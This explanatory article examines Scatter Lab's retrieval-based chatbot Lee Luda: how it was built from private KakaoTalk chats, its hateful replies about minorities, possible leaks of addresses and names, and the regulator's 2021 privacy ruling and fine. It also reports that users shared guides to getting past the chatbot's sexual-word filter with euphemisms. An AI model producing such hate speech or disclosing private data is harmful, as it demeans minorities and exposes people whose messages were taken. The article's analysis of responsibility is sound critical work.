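# Kim Jong-yoon and Scatter Lab's response to the Lee Luda chatbot controversy

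## Kim Jong-yoon, Scatter Lab and the chatbot Lee Luda

Kim Jong-yoon (김종윤, also romanised Jong-yun, Jong-youn and Jongyoun) is the co-founder and chief executive of Scatter Lab, a Seoul start-up that makes AI for everyday conversation. He became widely known in South Korea in January 2021 through the company's text chatbot, Lee Luda, which had the persona of a 20-year-old female student. Luda drew hundreds of thousands of users within three weeks, most of them teenagers. Scatter Lab then took it offline because it had made hateful remarks about minorities and users of another Scatter Lab app had found out that the company had used their private messages to build it.

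Kim and the company have since faced three questions: who is responsible for what a chatbot says, what counts as consent to the use of private messages, and what makes a companion product safe. All three depend on how Luda was built, a history that begins about ten years earlier with an app for people who wanted to know whether somebody liked them.

### From reading messages to answering them

Kim finished his studies at Yonsei University in Seoul in 2011, with sociology as a second major. The SMU Wiki entry *TextAt* (2015), which students at Singapore Management University compiled for a study trip to Korean start-ups, also credits him with an MBA. Since sociology was an undergraduate second major, this was more likely a first degree in business administration. His interest in mathematical sociology, which tries to describe social ties with formal models, is more relevant to the company.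 In his last semester he began a project on chat messages, looking for a more scientific way than guesswork to tell from people's texts how they felt about him. The project won a government grant. Kim had to choose between the project and a job at a conglomerate, and he founded Scatter Lab in August 2011.

The project became TextAt. Users uploaded a thread of messages and got back graphs and a report on where they stood with the other person. They could pay for a more thorough report. Kim had recruited old school friends who could program, but none of the team had run a commercial service. Hwang Sung-gu, an engineer who had just left the web portal Daum, had the room next to theirs at a start-up centre in eastern Seoul. Hwang told 요즘IT (Yozm IT), in *황성구 스캐터랩 CTO “관계의 가치를 기술로 구현하고 싶은 분들을 환영합니다”*, that TextAt's test version was already so popular that its site crashed, and that he agreed to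 help for one month. He stayed on as co-founder and chief technology officer.

According to SMU Wiki, TextAt officially launched in 2013 after two years of work on the analysis model. By 2015 the team had analysed 1.2 billion messages. That year it added Ginger, which read chats on the messaging app Between in real time and turned things a partner had mentioned into reminder cards. At the time, the company described its mission as using text analysis and statistics to understand what love is.

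Science of Love followed in 2016 and sold the same idea to a much larger audience. Users exported a conversation with the backup function in KakaoTalk, South Korea's dominant messaging app, then uploaded the file and paid roughly $4.50. The file contained the other person's messages as well as the customer's. The software analyzed details such as average reply time, who tended to write first, and which phrases and emojis each person used, then estimated whether the other person had romantic feelings.

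The analysis itself needed only one conversation at a time. Kept together, though, the files formed an enormous collection of informal written Korean, which developers of small-talk software lack. Scatter Lab was open about having it. At the PyCon Korea programmers' conference, the company's engineer Kim Jun-seong (2019) spoke about making a conversational AI out of 10 billion KakaoTalk messages, a figure given in the talk's title, *100억건의 카카오톡 데이터로 똑똑한 일상대화 인공지능 만들기*. Hwang says he started working on Luda the same year.

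### Why a friend

Kim explained his reasons at length in August 2021, seven months after Luda went offline, as he prepared its return. Describing the work as his "vocation," he told Chea (2021), in *Lee Lu-da 2.0*, that good relationships are scarce and unequally distributed. He said a state can address unequal income but has no policy for people whom nobody accepts as they are. He called this the "inequality of relationships" and believed AI could provide some of what these people lacked. As evidence, he cited letters users sent after the suspension, including one from a user whom Luda had wished a happy birthday when the user's parents had not.

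Kim was defending a damaged product when he said this, and letters from people who miss a service are weak evidence about its other users. Still, the aim seems to have been more than an afterthought. Hwang speaks of making "a friend for everyone". *이루다 Overview* (Yoon, 2023), a technical survey in slides by a researcher at Hanyang University, describes Luda's vision as more than a million people, conversations of more than 20 turns, and relationships lasting more than three years. Kim used much the same language when he relaunched Luda in 2022.

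Cho, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing How Users Display Self-Disclosure and Authenticity in Conversation with Human-Like Agents*, provide some independent evidence of how early users responded to the idea. They collected 639 screenshots of conversations with Luda that users had posted to a fan forum between 1 and 8 January 2021, coded what the users revealed in the chat, and compared its tone with the title of the post. Users voiced positive feelings or opinions in 150 cases (23 per cent). In only 49 cases were they equally warm in the chat and the title, while in 104 they were friendly to Luda in the chat but mocking or negative towards it in the title. More than half fitted no clear category. Users chose which screenshots to share, so the proportions can't stand for the whole user base, but they suggest that Kim Jong-yoon's letter-writers were real and a minority.

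### How the first Luda produced a reply

The first version of Luda was a retrieval-based chatbot, meaning it picked its replies from a store of sentences that real people had typed on KakaoTalk. Generative chatbots such as ChatGPT compose an answer piece by piece.

Scatter Lab began by training a model on conversations. It used the design of BERT, a language model that Google had published in 2018, and called its own version Dialogue-BERT. The model learned by guessing hidden words in a conversation and judging whether sentences were in the right order. According to Yoon, training on dialogue alone worked best. To show why, the slides compare an encyclopedia entry on a sixteenth-century admiral with a KakaoTalk exchange about going out for rice cakes; almost nothing in the entry would help a program reply to the exchange. By 2020 the model had 400 million parameters, the internal numbers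 adjusted during training, up from 100 million the year before. Its training data had grown from 32 to 400 gigabytes, and it could take the last ten turns of a conversation into account.

The Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), South Korea's privacy regulator, later put the training material at about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 users of TextAt and Science of Love, or nearly 16,000 messages per user. The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*, a summary of the regulator's decision, adds that the program selected its replies from a separate database of 100 million messages, all from women in their twenties. That choice fits Luda's persona. Scatter Lab also removed duplicates, poor sentences and out-of-character lines.

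When a user wrote something, the program went through two steps. It first converted the recent conversation into a list of numbers that stood for its meaning, and fetched from the database the sentences that lay closest by that measure. A second model then scored each fetched sentence as a continuation of the conversation. If *c* is the conversation so far, *R* the set of fetched sentences and *s* the score, the reply was

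$$r^* = \arg\max_{r \in R} s(c, r)$$

or in words, whichever sentence in *R* scored highest. Scatter Lab had tuned this second model on examples with "SSA" labels, short for sensibleness and specificity average, a measure of whether a reply makes sense and whether it is specific to what came before.

Scatter Lab also used filters, which are rules that remove or block text before a user sees it. The company said that it had filtered the stored data by deleting names, phone numbers and addresses, along with all digits and English letters, but the PIPC found that it had made no such effort with the training messages. Another filter checked conversations against a list of forbidden words. Kim told Chea that the list came from a six-month pilot with about 2,000 people and proved too short once 820,000 had talked to Luda.

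A hypothetical example shows how an address could get through. A 24-year-old woman writes to her boyfriend, "I'm at Haneul Villa behind the market, third floor, the blue door." In Korean script, with the number spelled out, her message contains no digits or English letters. Her boyfriend uploads the chat to Science of Love, and the message enters the response database without her name. Two years later, a teenager asks Luda where it lives. The program retrieves the woman's message, with a score of 0.91, along with "why do you want to know, lol" (0.74) and "still at school" (0.52). Luda replies with the woman's message, giving the teenager her address. The program has not malfunctioned, because an address is a sensible and very specific answer to the question, and the score doesn't measure whether anyone lives there.

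Luda can express prejudice in the same way. Suppose the teenager next asks what Luda thinks of immigrants, and the best-scoring sentence is "honestly, I can't stand them". Its author may have meant immigrants, but she may equally have meant her neighbours. The sentence contains no slur and names no group, so a list of forbidden words wouldn't block it, yet as an answer to this question it is about immigrants. Several of the replies that caused the outcry have this form. Moon (2021), in *Lee Lu-da outed as AI Frankenstein's monster*, quotes "I really hate it" as an answer about lesbianism, and "I personally think so" as an answer to a user who asked whether Luda meant that women's rights were unimportant. Kim made the same point in August, saying that "I don't like that person" is harmless in one conversation and discriminatory in another.

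Users could steer Luda, because their messages formed the context for its next reply, but a retrieval system doesn't add a user's insult to its stock of sentences unless the developer puts it there. Shim (2021), in *Foul-mouthed chatbot Luda brings belated lesson in AI ethics*, reported that users' interactions had fed the system, much as users of Microsoft's chatbot Tay had taught it racist language in 2016. Scatter Lab, however, said the offensive language came from the original data. On 8 January, Kim was still describing retraining as a plan, with first results due within the quarter.

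Yoon lists ease of control as an advantage of retrieval, since a developer can delete a bad sentence. The drawback on the same slide is that everything depends on the database, and so on the work of curating it. A reviewer who read one sentence every second, eight hours a day without a day off, would need about nine and a half years to read all 100 million. Scatter Lab moved to a generative model for Luda 2.0, the 2022 version.

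### From launch to suspension

- 23 December 2020: Scatter Lab launches Luda on Facebook Messenger.
- Early January 2021: Luda passes 320,000 users, about 210,000 of them active daily. Choi, in *Sexual Harassment, Homophobia, and KakaoTalk Chat Collection*, reports that 85 per cent are teenagers and 12 per cent are in their twenties. Complaints begin over users who draw the chatbot into sexual conversations and share the results.
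- 8 January: Kim responds on the company's blog, conceding that keywords cannot block every inappropriate conversation. Screenshots of remarks about lesbians, disabled people, Black people and subway seats for pregnant women spread over the following days.
- 10 January: Science of Love users protest that their KakaoTalk conversations have leaked, and a hashtag campaign calls for Luda's suspension.
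- 11 January: Users open a chat room to prepare a class action, as Bu, in *Hate Speech and Personal Information Leak Allegations... AI 'Iruda' Controversy Continues*, reports. The PIPC and the Korea Internet & Security Agency begin fact-finding. Scatter Lab, after consulting outside lawyers, announces that it is suspending the service.
- 15 January: Scatter Lab decides to discard Luda's database and its conversation model.

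Accounts differ on the date of the suspension. DW's *'Deepfakes' rattle South Korea's tech culture* (2021) dates the company's announcement to 11 January, 19 days after the launch. Chea's *Scatter Lab investigated, but not for odd messages* (2021), written that same week, places it on the Monday, which was the 11th. Other reports give 12 January. On the afternoon of the 11th, company officials were still telling reporters that a statement would come later that day, so the later date may be that of the next day's news.

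The user figures vary more. On 11 January, Hwang Yoon-joo's *'AI Iruda' Developer, "Considering Temporary Service Suspension"* put them at over 400,000, while Lee's *Controversial chatbot leaves lessons on AI use ethics* gives more than 750,000 in three weeks, as does the Future of Privacy Forum. The lower numbers are probably older counts, since the service was growing very fast. The early total of 70 million "conversations" must refer to single messages, since it works out at about 220 for each of the 320,000 users.

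How much personal information Luda gave out is harder to establish. Kim Bo-eun (2021) writes in *Kakao hit for mishandling customer data* that the chatbot's answers contained names, addresses and bank account numbers. Account numbers could not have appeared if the company had really stripped every digit from the response database. Kim Jong-yoon later maintained that of about 20 disputed screenshots, 19 were "either manipulated or mosaics", but he offered Chea no proof. An address written only in Korean words would still have survived the removal of digits and English letters.

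On 15 January, Scatter Lab decided to destroy both the stored sentences and the model that chose among them. Koo reports in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded* that the company would wait until the two agencies had finished investigating. It still maintained that neither part could expose anyone, because the database held only separate, de-identified sentences and the model stored its data as numerical vectors. The point about vectors applies only to the model, since users received text from the database. Scatter Lab offered to delete the original conversations in Science of Love and TextAt only for users who asked.

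## Responsibility for hate speech and for users' abuse of the chatbot

By the time Scatter Lab took Luda offline, people were angry about several things. Luda had made hateful remarks about minorities, users had sexually abused a character that the company presented as a young woman, and some users had tried to provoke offensive replies. Much of the argument about blame treated these as one problem, though who was at fault depends a good deal on which of them is being discussed.

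### What Luda and its users did

Bu reports in *AI 'Iruda' Faces Hate Speech Controversy* that when a user asked about Black people, Luda answered that "they look creepy". A widely quoted reply about disability is less clear than it looks in English. In Bu's translation, the user asks about somebody being disabled, and Luda replies, "They have no choice but to die." In Moon's, the user asks what Luda would do if it were disabled, and Luda replies, "I'd rather die." Both replies are ugly, but only the one in Bu's translation is about other people. Korean sentences often leave out the subject, so both translations may come from the same screenshot.

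The sexual abuse came to light earlier. On 30 December, a week after the launch, a post treating Luda as a sexual object appeared on the forum Arca.live. Users then shared guides, including one titled "How to make Luda a sex slave". Luda had a list of forbidden sexual words, which some users tried to get round with euphemisms.

Deliberate provocation can be hard to tell from ordinary conversation. On 9 January Lee Jae-woong, founder of Daum and former head of the car-sharing company Socar, posted a screenshot in which a user asks Luda why it is so sensitive about lesbians and why it dislikes them. Luda answers that it really hates homosexuality, as Choi Eun-young reports in *'Female College Student AI' Iruda Faces Homophobia Controversy*. The user may have asked a loaded question to provoke Luda, or may have been reacting to something Luda had just written.

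*Evaluating How Users Game and Display Conversation with Human-Like Agents* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2022), a second paper on the same 639 forum screenshots, gives a rough count of each kind of exchange. Three researchers labelled each conversation by its topic and by what the user seemed to want. The topic was sexual perversion or harassment in 89 conversations (14 per cent) and hate speech or controversial social issues in 61 (10 per cent). The researchers judged that the user was testing Luda with hate speech, harassment or questions about social issues in 126 conversations (20 per cent), and wasn't testing anything in 314 (almost half).

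The coders agreed only moderately, with kappa scores just above 0.6, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers also stopped at 8 January because trolls then flooded the forum. But they noticed that in some of the hate-speech conversations, Luda brought up the offensive matter first, to users who weren't testing it and who posted the result in astonishment. They don't say how many of these conversations there were, but even a few show that users didn't elicit all of the hate speech.

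### Kim's post of 8 January

Kim answered the public's questions on the company's blog on Friday 8 January, when users' sexual abuse of the chatbot was still the main story. The Korea Herald's *CEO says controversial AI chatbot 'Luda' will socialize in time* (2021) reports most of his reasoning.

Kim said, strangely for someone defending the company, that he had expected people to treat Luda in socially unacceptable ways, because experience with its earlier services had made this obvious. In March 2016 Microsoft had withdrawn Tay, a Twitter chatbot that turned racist within 16 hours, and its research vice-president Peter Lee took "full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time". Kim had foreseen the abuse and had Tay's example to go by, so he needed to show that the company was ready for it.

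He also said that gender made little difference, and that people swear at and harass an AI whether they are men or women and whether its character is male or female. He said Luda was female because the female version happened to come first in the development schedule. Scatter Lab had no male version on the market to compare with Luda, so his claim about gender was a guess. The opposite claim isn't much better supported. Gendered Innovations, a Stanford project on sex and gender in research, states that people often harass feminised chatbots, but that doesn't rule out their harassing male ones too. Gender did at least affect the kind of abuse, since forum posts called Luda a "slut".

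Kim then wrote that Luda's filters had blocked certain keywords from the start, but that no keyword list can stop every inappropriate conversation, and that staff were adding missing keywords as they went. He was right about the limits of keyword lists, but a company that knows those limits and expects abuse has a reason not to rely on such lists.

Finally, Kim promised that the company would use hostile attacks to train Luda. Human labellers would mark which remarks were acceptable, and the company would apply the first results within the first quarter. Bu quotes him as saying that Luda would come to understand more precisely that bad words are bad, instead of blindly repeating them. In the meantime, for up to twelve weeks, Luda would keep talking to hundreds of thousands of people with a filter whose limits Kim had just explained.

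Kim used the same plan to reject the comparison with Tay. He supposed that Tay had learned directly from its users, whereas Luda would not immediately apply what users told it. He was probably right about the difference, and DW's description of a chatbot "hijacked by users" fits Tay better than Luda. But the difference makes Scatter Lab's position worse. If users taught Tay its racism, they share the blame for it. Users on Facebook Messenger had not taught Luda to say it found lesbians disgusting, because those words were already in the response database when the company launched it.

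### The apology of 11 January

Three days later the company suspended the service and apologised for Luda's discriminatory remarks about minority groups, according to Bu's *AI 'Iruda' Service Temporarily Suspended*. It also regretted not telling Science of Love users clearly enough about its use of their messages, though it maintained that its privacy policy had covered this. It promised clearer consent procedures and a better algorithm, and said Luda would return after a period of improvement. It predicted that AI would hold human-level conversations within five years, and hoped that such AI would comfort marginalised people and social minorities.

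In its apology, the company also said that it had filtered discriminatory terms and hateful expressions about particular groups as soon as they came up in beta testing, and that it had already dealt with the cases known so far. It meant this as a defence, but it was also admitting that it had seen Luda produce hate speech before the launch and had responded by adding to a filter. Kim's post, which was about how users behave, had left open whether he had foreseen anything other than harassment. The Guardian's *South Korean AI chatbot pulled from Facebook after hate speech towards minorities* (2021) reports the company as saying that it had taken every precaution against language that offended social norms. By August, Kim was calling the same filtering "insufficient".

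Bu's account of the apology does not mention the sexual abuse, which was the subject of Kim's post three days earlier. *Navigating Gendered Anthropomorphism in AI Ethics* (Oh, 2025) identifies a similar gap in the company's 2022 ethics checklist, which covers the matter in a single general sentence.

The company also asked for patience with what it called a "childlike AI that has just started talking with people" (quoted in Listening2Lesbians' *South Korea AI chatbot pulled after it started hating lesbians*, 2021). Oh objects that developers who talk this way shift their own responsibility onto everyone who uses the product. The comparison is also poor, because a child learns from whoever talks to it, and Kim had just explained that Luda didn't. The company had also given Luda the character of a 20-year-old student.

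### Whether "no filter is perfect" excuses the launch

Lee Jae-woong, the company's most forceful critic on this question, blamed it more than the people who misused the chatbot, because it had released a service that fell below the level of social consensus. He wrote that the company could not blame its software or training data, because people select the data and can correct it. He wanted Scatter Lab to suspend Luda and bring it back only after it passed at least a minimum test for discrimination and hate. On 11 January, the Korea AI Ethics Association called for an immediate suspension, according to the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures.

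Others spread the blame more widely. Jeon Chang-bae, the head of that association, told Shim that both developers and users should follow ethical guidelines. He thought the company should have built a separate AI to vet its language data, but that this was not yet technically possible. A primary-school teacher in the same article suspected that homes and schools had failed. Yonhap's *Chatbot Luda controversy leave questions over AI ethics, data collection* (2021) quotes Namgung Hoon, the chief executive of Kakao Games, who wrote that Luda itself was not guilty of embodying the young generation's prejudices. He also worried that a young industry would be regulated badly. Namgung is right that a program can't be guilty of anything, but its maker may be. Most of the users were teenagers, and any developer should expect teenagers to test what they can make a chatbot say.

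"No filter is perfect" is true even of very bad filters, so it can't show that Scatter Lab's was good enough. It is a fair excuse for the errors that remain after a company has done what it reasonably could. Whether it applies here depends on what else Scatter Lab could reasonably have done in December 2020.

Even if Jeon was right about vetting the data, Scatter Lab had at least one fairly easy option. In the notorious exchanges about lesbians, Black people and disabled people, the user's message named the group. The company could have filtered users' messages for those names and sent a stock reply instead of whatever sentence the program had found. But a lesbian user who mentioned that she is a lesbian would then be brushed off by a chatbot meant to be an accepting friend. Critics had already attacked Apple for something similar, after leaked documents showed that it had programmed Siri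 to deflect questions about feminism. Still, changing the subject would harm the user much less than calling her disgusting.

The best reply on the company's side rests on the numbers that Kim gave Chea, about 2,000 testers against 820,000 users. (Choi and Hong (2021), in *Identifying Issue Changes of AI Chatbot "Iruda" Case and Its Implications*, put the testers at 1,500.) Suppose that each user has a probability *p* of running into a particular fault. The chance that a pilot of 2,000 people reveals it is

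$$1-(1-p)^{2000}$$

The pilot would have about a 10 per cent chance of revealing a fault that one user in 20,000 meets. After the launch, about 41 people would see it, enough to cause a scandal. On this view, no pilot of a realistic size could have found every fault, and the company had to release the chatbot to find the rest. The harm in the meantime was a nasty sentence in a chat window that the user could close, and Scatter Lab withdrew the product within days of the outcry.

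This is a good defence for rare faults, but the faults that did the damage were probably not rare. Luda's replies varied with the conversation, but a tester with a list of minorities could have asked about each one several times in an afternoon. The calculation also supports a slower launch. Had the company let in 20,000 people and then 100,000, it would have found many of the rarer faults while exposing far fewer people to them. The company had filters and ran a six-month pilot, so it was not indifferent to the risk. But the fact that no filter is perfect doesn't excuse launching on a scale that its precautions couldn't support.

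Users bear more of the blame for hate speech from the chatbot the harder they worked to get it. Someone who asks a plain question about Black people bears none, while someone who spends an evening using euphemisms to get past the filter, then publishes a guide for others, bears most of the blame for those conversations. The company still bears some responsibility for them, because it knew there would be such users and took nine days after the first notorious post to respond publicly.

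Chea noted on 14 January that the authorities were investigating Scatter Lab over privacy, but that nobody had reported an investigation of Luda's remarks. South Korea had no comprehensive anti-discrimination law, though the Justice Party lawmaker Jang Hye-young had proposed one. Lee Jae-woong argued that once her bill passed, chatbots would have to stop learning or expressing discrimination.

### The choice of a young woman

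Feminist critics faulted the decision to give the chatbot a young woman's character in the first place. Oh argues that the company built a narrow idea of femininity into the product. Luda's language came from conversations in a dating-advice app, so it reproduced the way young women write to men they are attracted to. The company then removed lines that didn't suit a female student, such as talk of military service or professional work. Oh also stresses that South Korea had recently gone through the "Nth Room" case, in which men used the messaging app Telegram to trade sexually exploitative videos obtained through blackmail. Guides to making a "sex slave" out of Luda spread in the same male-dominated online culture.

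Scatter Lab's product chief, Choi Ye-ji, gave a different explanation in a broadcast interview. She said the team had considered both sexes, but most of its members were women and thought they would write a female character better. She added that the main audience was teenage girls and women in their twenties and thirties. Kim made a similar argument in August, telling Chea that the developers were women who cared about women's rights and that he couldn't accept that they had made Luda for sexual harassment. This doesn't contradict his January remark about the development schedule. Oh replies that the chief executive, the co-founders and most of the engineers are men.

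The number of women on the team does little to settle the question of responsibility, because even a team of women can unintentionally build a character that rewards harassment. There is some evidence that this team did. Cho and colleagues observed that Luda seemed to enjoy offensive or insulting messages so often that they had to tell their coders to judge only the user's words, to avoid classifying harassment as romance. Such replies would be expected from a program that looks for the most fitting response in messages between couples. Real women had also written those replies to somebody they trusted, which makes it harder to argue that the users were only talking to a machine.

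The strongest part of the criticism is about how Luda behaved under abuse, and neither Kim nor Choi Ye-ji answered it. The company could have changed that behaviour and kept the character. Gendered Innovations recommends that chatbots push back when people harass them. The broader claim, that a young female character invites abuse that a male one would escape, needs a comparison that nobody had made with Luda. Oh hesitates to put the blame solely on the developers because the public never learned whether the original conversations contained abusive or discriminatory language. This is too cautious, because Scatter Lab had the messages and could check them.

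### Studies of the debate

Oh calls the affair "a pivotal moment that inaugurated nationwide discourses" about AI ethics in South Korea. The paper is a qualitative study of a single case, based on a line-by-line reading of the company's ethics checklist and other public statements. That is a reasonable way to learn what Scatter Lab stressed and left out, but it can't establish what the country was discussing before January 2021. Some discussion must have already begun, since the Korea AI Ethics Association cited its own charter when it called for Luda's suspension.

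In *The Impact of Ethical Issues on Public Understanding of Artificial Intelligence*, Kim and Kim (2021) used language-processing software to analyze news articles and comments about Luda, and combined this with a qualitative analysis of the literature. They found that people's concerns about data were mainly about how it had been collected and what it contained. Kim and Kim attribute these concerns to a growing understanding of AI, which the affair had itself encouraged. This explanation is more of an interpretation, because a worried comment under a news story is good evidence of worry but much weaker evidence that its writer understands AI.

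Choi and Hong, of the state-funded Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, studied press coverage of the controversy. They collected 963 articles from the portal Naver, removed duplicates, very short pieces and news round-ups, and used software to sort the remaining 849 into 16 topics based on which words occurred together. Only six of the articles date from before 8 January. Of the 340 from the next five days, 24 per cent were mainly about discrimination and hate, 18 per cent about sexual harassment, and 33 per cent about the collection or leaking of personal data. Between 16 January and 9 February, the largest topic was the users' class action, at 27 per cent, while regulation of discrimination by AI accounted for 10 per cent. The harassment of Luda was no longer a topic, and the quarrel between men and women had shifted to fan fiction that sexualises male pop idols.

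The percentages are rough, because the method gives each article a single topic and the researchers named the topics themselves, but the change is large enough to be clear despite this. After the suspension, the press wrote less about what Luda had said and more about the private messages Scatter Lab had used to make it.

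## Consent to the use of private messages as training data

Scatter Lab never denied that it had built Luda from private chats. In January 2021 it argued that the people who uploaded the chats had agreed to this, and that it had removed identifying details. These are separate defences under the Personal Information Protection Act (PIPA). A company may use messages that still contain names if it has valid consent, and it may sometimes use messages without consent if it has disguised them well enough.

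### Consent, purpose and pseudonymisation

PIPA covers information about a living person that identifies them, either alone or when easily combined with other information. A message can therefore be personal information even if it contains no name.

A company that relies on consent must tell people beforehand what it will collect, why and for how long, and that they may refuse. The Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC)'s *인공지능(AI) 개인정보보호 자율점검표* (2021), a checklist for AI developers, explains how this applies to training data. Its model consent form names the messaging service the chats come from, gives the purpose as developing a particular chatbot's algorithm, and states the period in months. As an example of bad practice, the PIPC describes a company that lists broad purposes in its privacy policy, links to it, and treats users as having agreed whether or not they looked at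 it. The PIPC published the checklist a month after ruling on Scatter Lab, so the company couldn't have followed it, but the law already required companies to inform people clearly.

Consent covers only the purpose people agreed to. For anything else, the company needs new consent or another legal ground. PIPA does allow some further use that is reasonably related to the original purpose, depending on how closely the two are related, whether people could have predicted the use, whether it unfairly harms their interests, and how well the company protects the data. The PIPC considers that using customers' data to improve the service they signed up for normally passes this test.

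Pseudonymisation means deleting or replacing parts of the data so that nobody can identify a person without additional information. Since a 2020 amendment, companies may use pseudonymised data without consent for statistics, scientific research, public-interest archives and similar purposes. Scientific research includes technology development and privately funded research that use scientific methods. The PIPC accepts that training an AI model can count as research, but says that running a service generally can't. A company that wants to show people's pseudonymised data to its users must ask those people for consent again or make the data truly anonymous.

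### The user who accepted, and the person at the other end

The privacy policies of TextAt and Science of Love listed "new service development" among the purposes of collecting data. Scatter Lab treated logging in as consent to this, according to *Case Study of the AI Chatting Service's Violation of the PIPA* (Park, 2021). In January 2021 the company still saw "no legal issue" with this consent, Asia Economy reported. Scatter Lab promised to exclude the data of users who objected from Luda's database in future, but did not say how they could ask for deletion.

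Park, a lawyer in private practice, explains that companies write such vague clauses because it is hard to go back to everyone for permission once they think of a use for old chats or recordings. They ask at the start instead, in abstract terms. The difficulty is real, but vague wording does not resolve it.

Critics of Scatter Lab would find consent hardest to dispute for a user who had read the clause allowing the company to use her chat for "new service development." She had paid to have software read the chat, so she presumably didn't mind that. If Scatter Lab had used it to make Science of Love better at guessing who liked whom, she would have had little to complain about. Training the model behind Luda was further from what she had signed up for, though that model only scored sentences and couldn't repeat hers. Putting her sentences into the response database was much worse, because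 strangers could then read them word for word as Luda's replies, which nothing in the clause would have led her to expect.

The PIPC's reasoning was similar. According to Park, it doubted that users had agreed to the development of a new service in which other people might see their conversations. It also said that users couldn't have anticipated Luda from the phrase, which restricted their control over their own information and exposed them to harm they couldn't predict. The concern about others seeing the conversations applies much better to the 100 million sentences in the response database than to the rest of the training data, but the PIPC found that both training and operation went beyond the original purpose.

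That was probably right for training too. If "new service development" covers a chatbot for strangers on Facebook, it covers almost anything, and a user who accepts it has not decided anything about her messages. However, the case against the training rests mostly on users' control over their information, while the case against the database also rests on the risk of exposure.

The other person in the chat had not agreed to anything. In the earlier example of the woman at Haneul Villa, whose address Luda gave to a stranger, the Science of Love user was her boyfriend. Consent has to come from the person the information is about, so he couldn't give it for her, even if a better consent form had informed him.

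Scatter Lab could reply that if everyone in a chat had to agree, Science of Love would have been unlawful from the start, and so would many services to which people upload letters or address books. People also show their friends messages all the time, and few would say that they need the sender's permission. But analysing a message for the person who received it is different from keeping it for the company's own purposes. A man who asks a friend or an app what his girlfriend's message means is trying to understand something she wrote to him. Scatter Lab kept such messages for years and used them to make a product for other people.

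PIPA gives some protection to a woman who never used the app but whose boyfriend shared their messages with the company. If she asks, the company must tell her where it got her personal information, what it is for, and that she can demand that the company stop using it. But she would first have to know that the company had her messages, which is unlikely unless her boyfriend told her. In its checklist, the Personal Information Protection Commission also tells developers who pseudonymise chats to deal with identifying or private details about anyone in the text, not just the speakers' names, which matters more for someone who never used the app than the wording of the privacy policy.

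### The decision of 28 April 2021

The PIPC ruled about 100 days after it had begun investigating. It was the first time that South Korea had sanctioned an AI company for indiscriminate use of personal information. The violations listed by Jo, in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' Developer Fined 103.3 Million Won for 'KakaoTalk Conversation Theft'*, add up to the eight that the PIPC announced:

| Service | Violation |
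|---|---|
| TextAt and Science of Love | Collecting data from children under 14 without a guardian's consent |
| TextAt and Science of Love | Processing information about users' sex lives without separate consent |
| TextAt and Science of Love | Failing to inform people clearly and obtain their consent |
| TextAt and Science of Love | Keeping the data of people who had closed their accounts |
| TextAt and Science of Love | Failing to destroy or separately store the data of people inactive for over a year |
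| Lee Luda | Collecting data from children under 14 without a guardian's consent |
| Lee Luda | Using KakaoTalk sentences for training and operation beyond the purpose of collection |
| GitHub | Publishing pseudonymised data that contained identifying information |

Five of the eight violations concern the older apps and would have been violations even if Luda had never existed. Some of them also made the problem with Luda's training data more serious than an unclear clause alone would have. People who had closed their accounts could reasonably have thought that their chats had been deleted, and a dating-advice app attracts messages about sex.

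Press reports disagree about how much data was involved. According to Park, the PIPC counted both the training data and the response database in sentences. Other accounts round the 9.4 billion sentences used for training to "10 billion". Yonhap's *Developer of AI chatbot service fined for massive personal data breach* (2021) reports 9.4 billion "conversations", which can't be right, since it would mean more than 15,000 conversations for each user. Jo's opening sentence gives 600,000 as the number of conversations, but that was the number of users.

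The figure of 600,000 also leaves out people who took part in the uploaded chats but were not users themselves, and there would have been many of them. Scatter Lab probably used messages from well over 600,000 people, and possibly more than twice that many.

The usual figure of 200,000 children combines three services. Yonhap gives 48,000 for TextAt, 120,000 for Science of Love and 39,000 for Luda, a total of 207,000 that may count children twice if they used more than one service. Scatter Lab collected the data of the 39,000 children through Luda, and their old messages weren't necessarily used to train it. None of the services had an age limit.

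The PIPC found that Scatter Lab had left names and other details in the training sentences, which undermines the pseudonymisation defence for training, even if the training was research. Scatter Lab said it had filtered the sentences in the response database, but it used that database to run a service, which the PIPC doesn't regard as research, however well the data is pseudonymised.

Park thinks the law is too strict on companies here, because finding every personal detail in free text is practically impossible. He would like companies not to be punished for details they miss without intent or gross negligence. That seems reasonable for a company that has made a serious attempt to find them. This exemption wouldn't have helped Scatter Lab with the training data, where the PIPC found no attempt.

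### The sentences on GitHub

From October 2019 to January 2021, Scatter Lab also published AI models on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It posted 1,431 KakaoTalk sentences with them, which included 22 first names, 34 place names, and information about people's sex and whether they were friends or lovers. The Future of Privacy Forum says the place names did not identify districts or neighbourhoods, but Jo and Park both report that they did.

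The PIPC treated these sentences as pseudonymised data and found that Scatter Lab had broken Article 28-2(2) of PIPA, which requires a company that gives such data to others to leave out anything that could help to identify a person. Most programmers could not identify someone from a first name and a neighbourhood, but a former boyfriend might, particularly if he remembered the conversation. The PIPC made the same general point in a later checklist, warning that when a company publishes data to everybody, somebody may already have the other information needed to identify a person.

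These few sentences also show how hard it is to clean data on Luda's scale, where a filter that misses very little can still leave thousands of names. Roughly one sentence in 65 contained a name. If names had survived in the response database at a hundredth of that rate, it would have contained about 15,000. The two sets may have been filtered differently, so this isn't an estimate of what Luda could reveal.

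### The fine and the promised deletion

The PIPC imposed a penalty surcharge of 55.5 million won and administrative fines of 47.8 million won, a total of 103.3 million won (about $92,900). This is about 172 won, or 15 US cents, for each of the 600,000 users. Even for a start-up, that is a low price for the data that made its main product possible. The PIPC also ordered corrective measures, which may have cost the company more than the penalties.

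Yoon Jong-in, chairman of the Personal Information Protection Commission, said that companies may not use information collected for one service indiscriminately in another without clearly telling people and getting their consent. He also said that even the experts had disagreed and that the debate had been unusually intense. Their disagreement counts slightly in Scatter Lab's favour, because the rules on pseudonymisation were new and companies had few precedents. But the experts are unlikely to have disagreed about whether to keep the chats of people who had closed their accounts.

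Scatter Lab, which had seen no legal problem in January, accepted full responsibility the same day and promised to make the corrections. It said it was already restricting its services for children under 14 and improving its protection of personal data.

It is unclear whether the company kept its January promise to destroy Luda's database and conversation model. In Yonhap's account of its response to the ruling, the company mentions corrective measures and new safeguards but doesn't confirm that it destroyed them. Outsiders would have found this hard to check because only Scatter Lab knew what copies it had.

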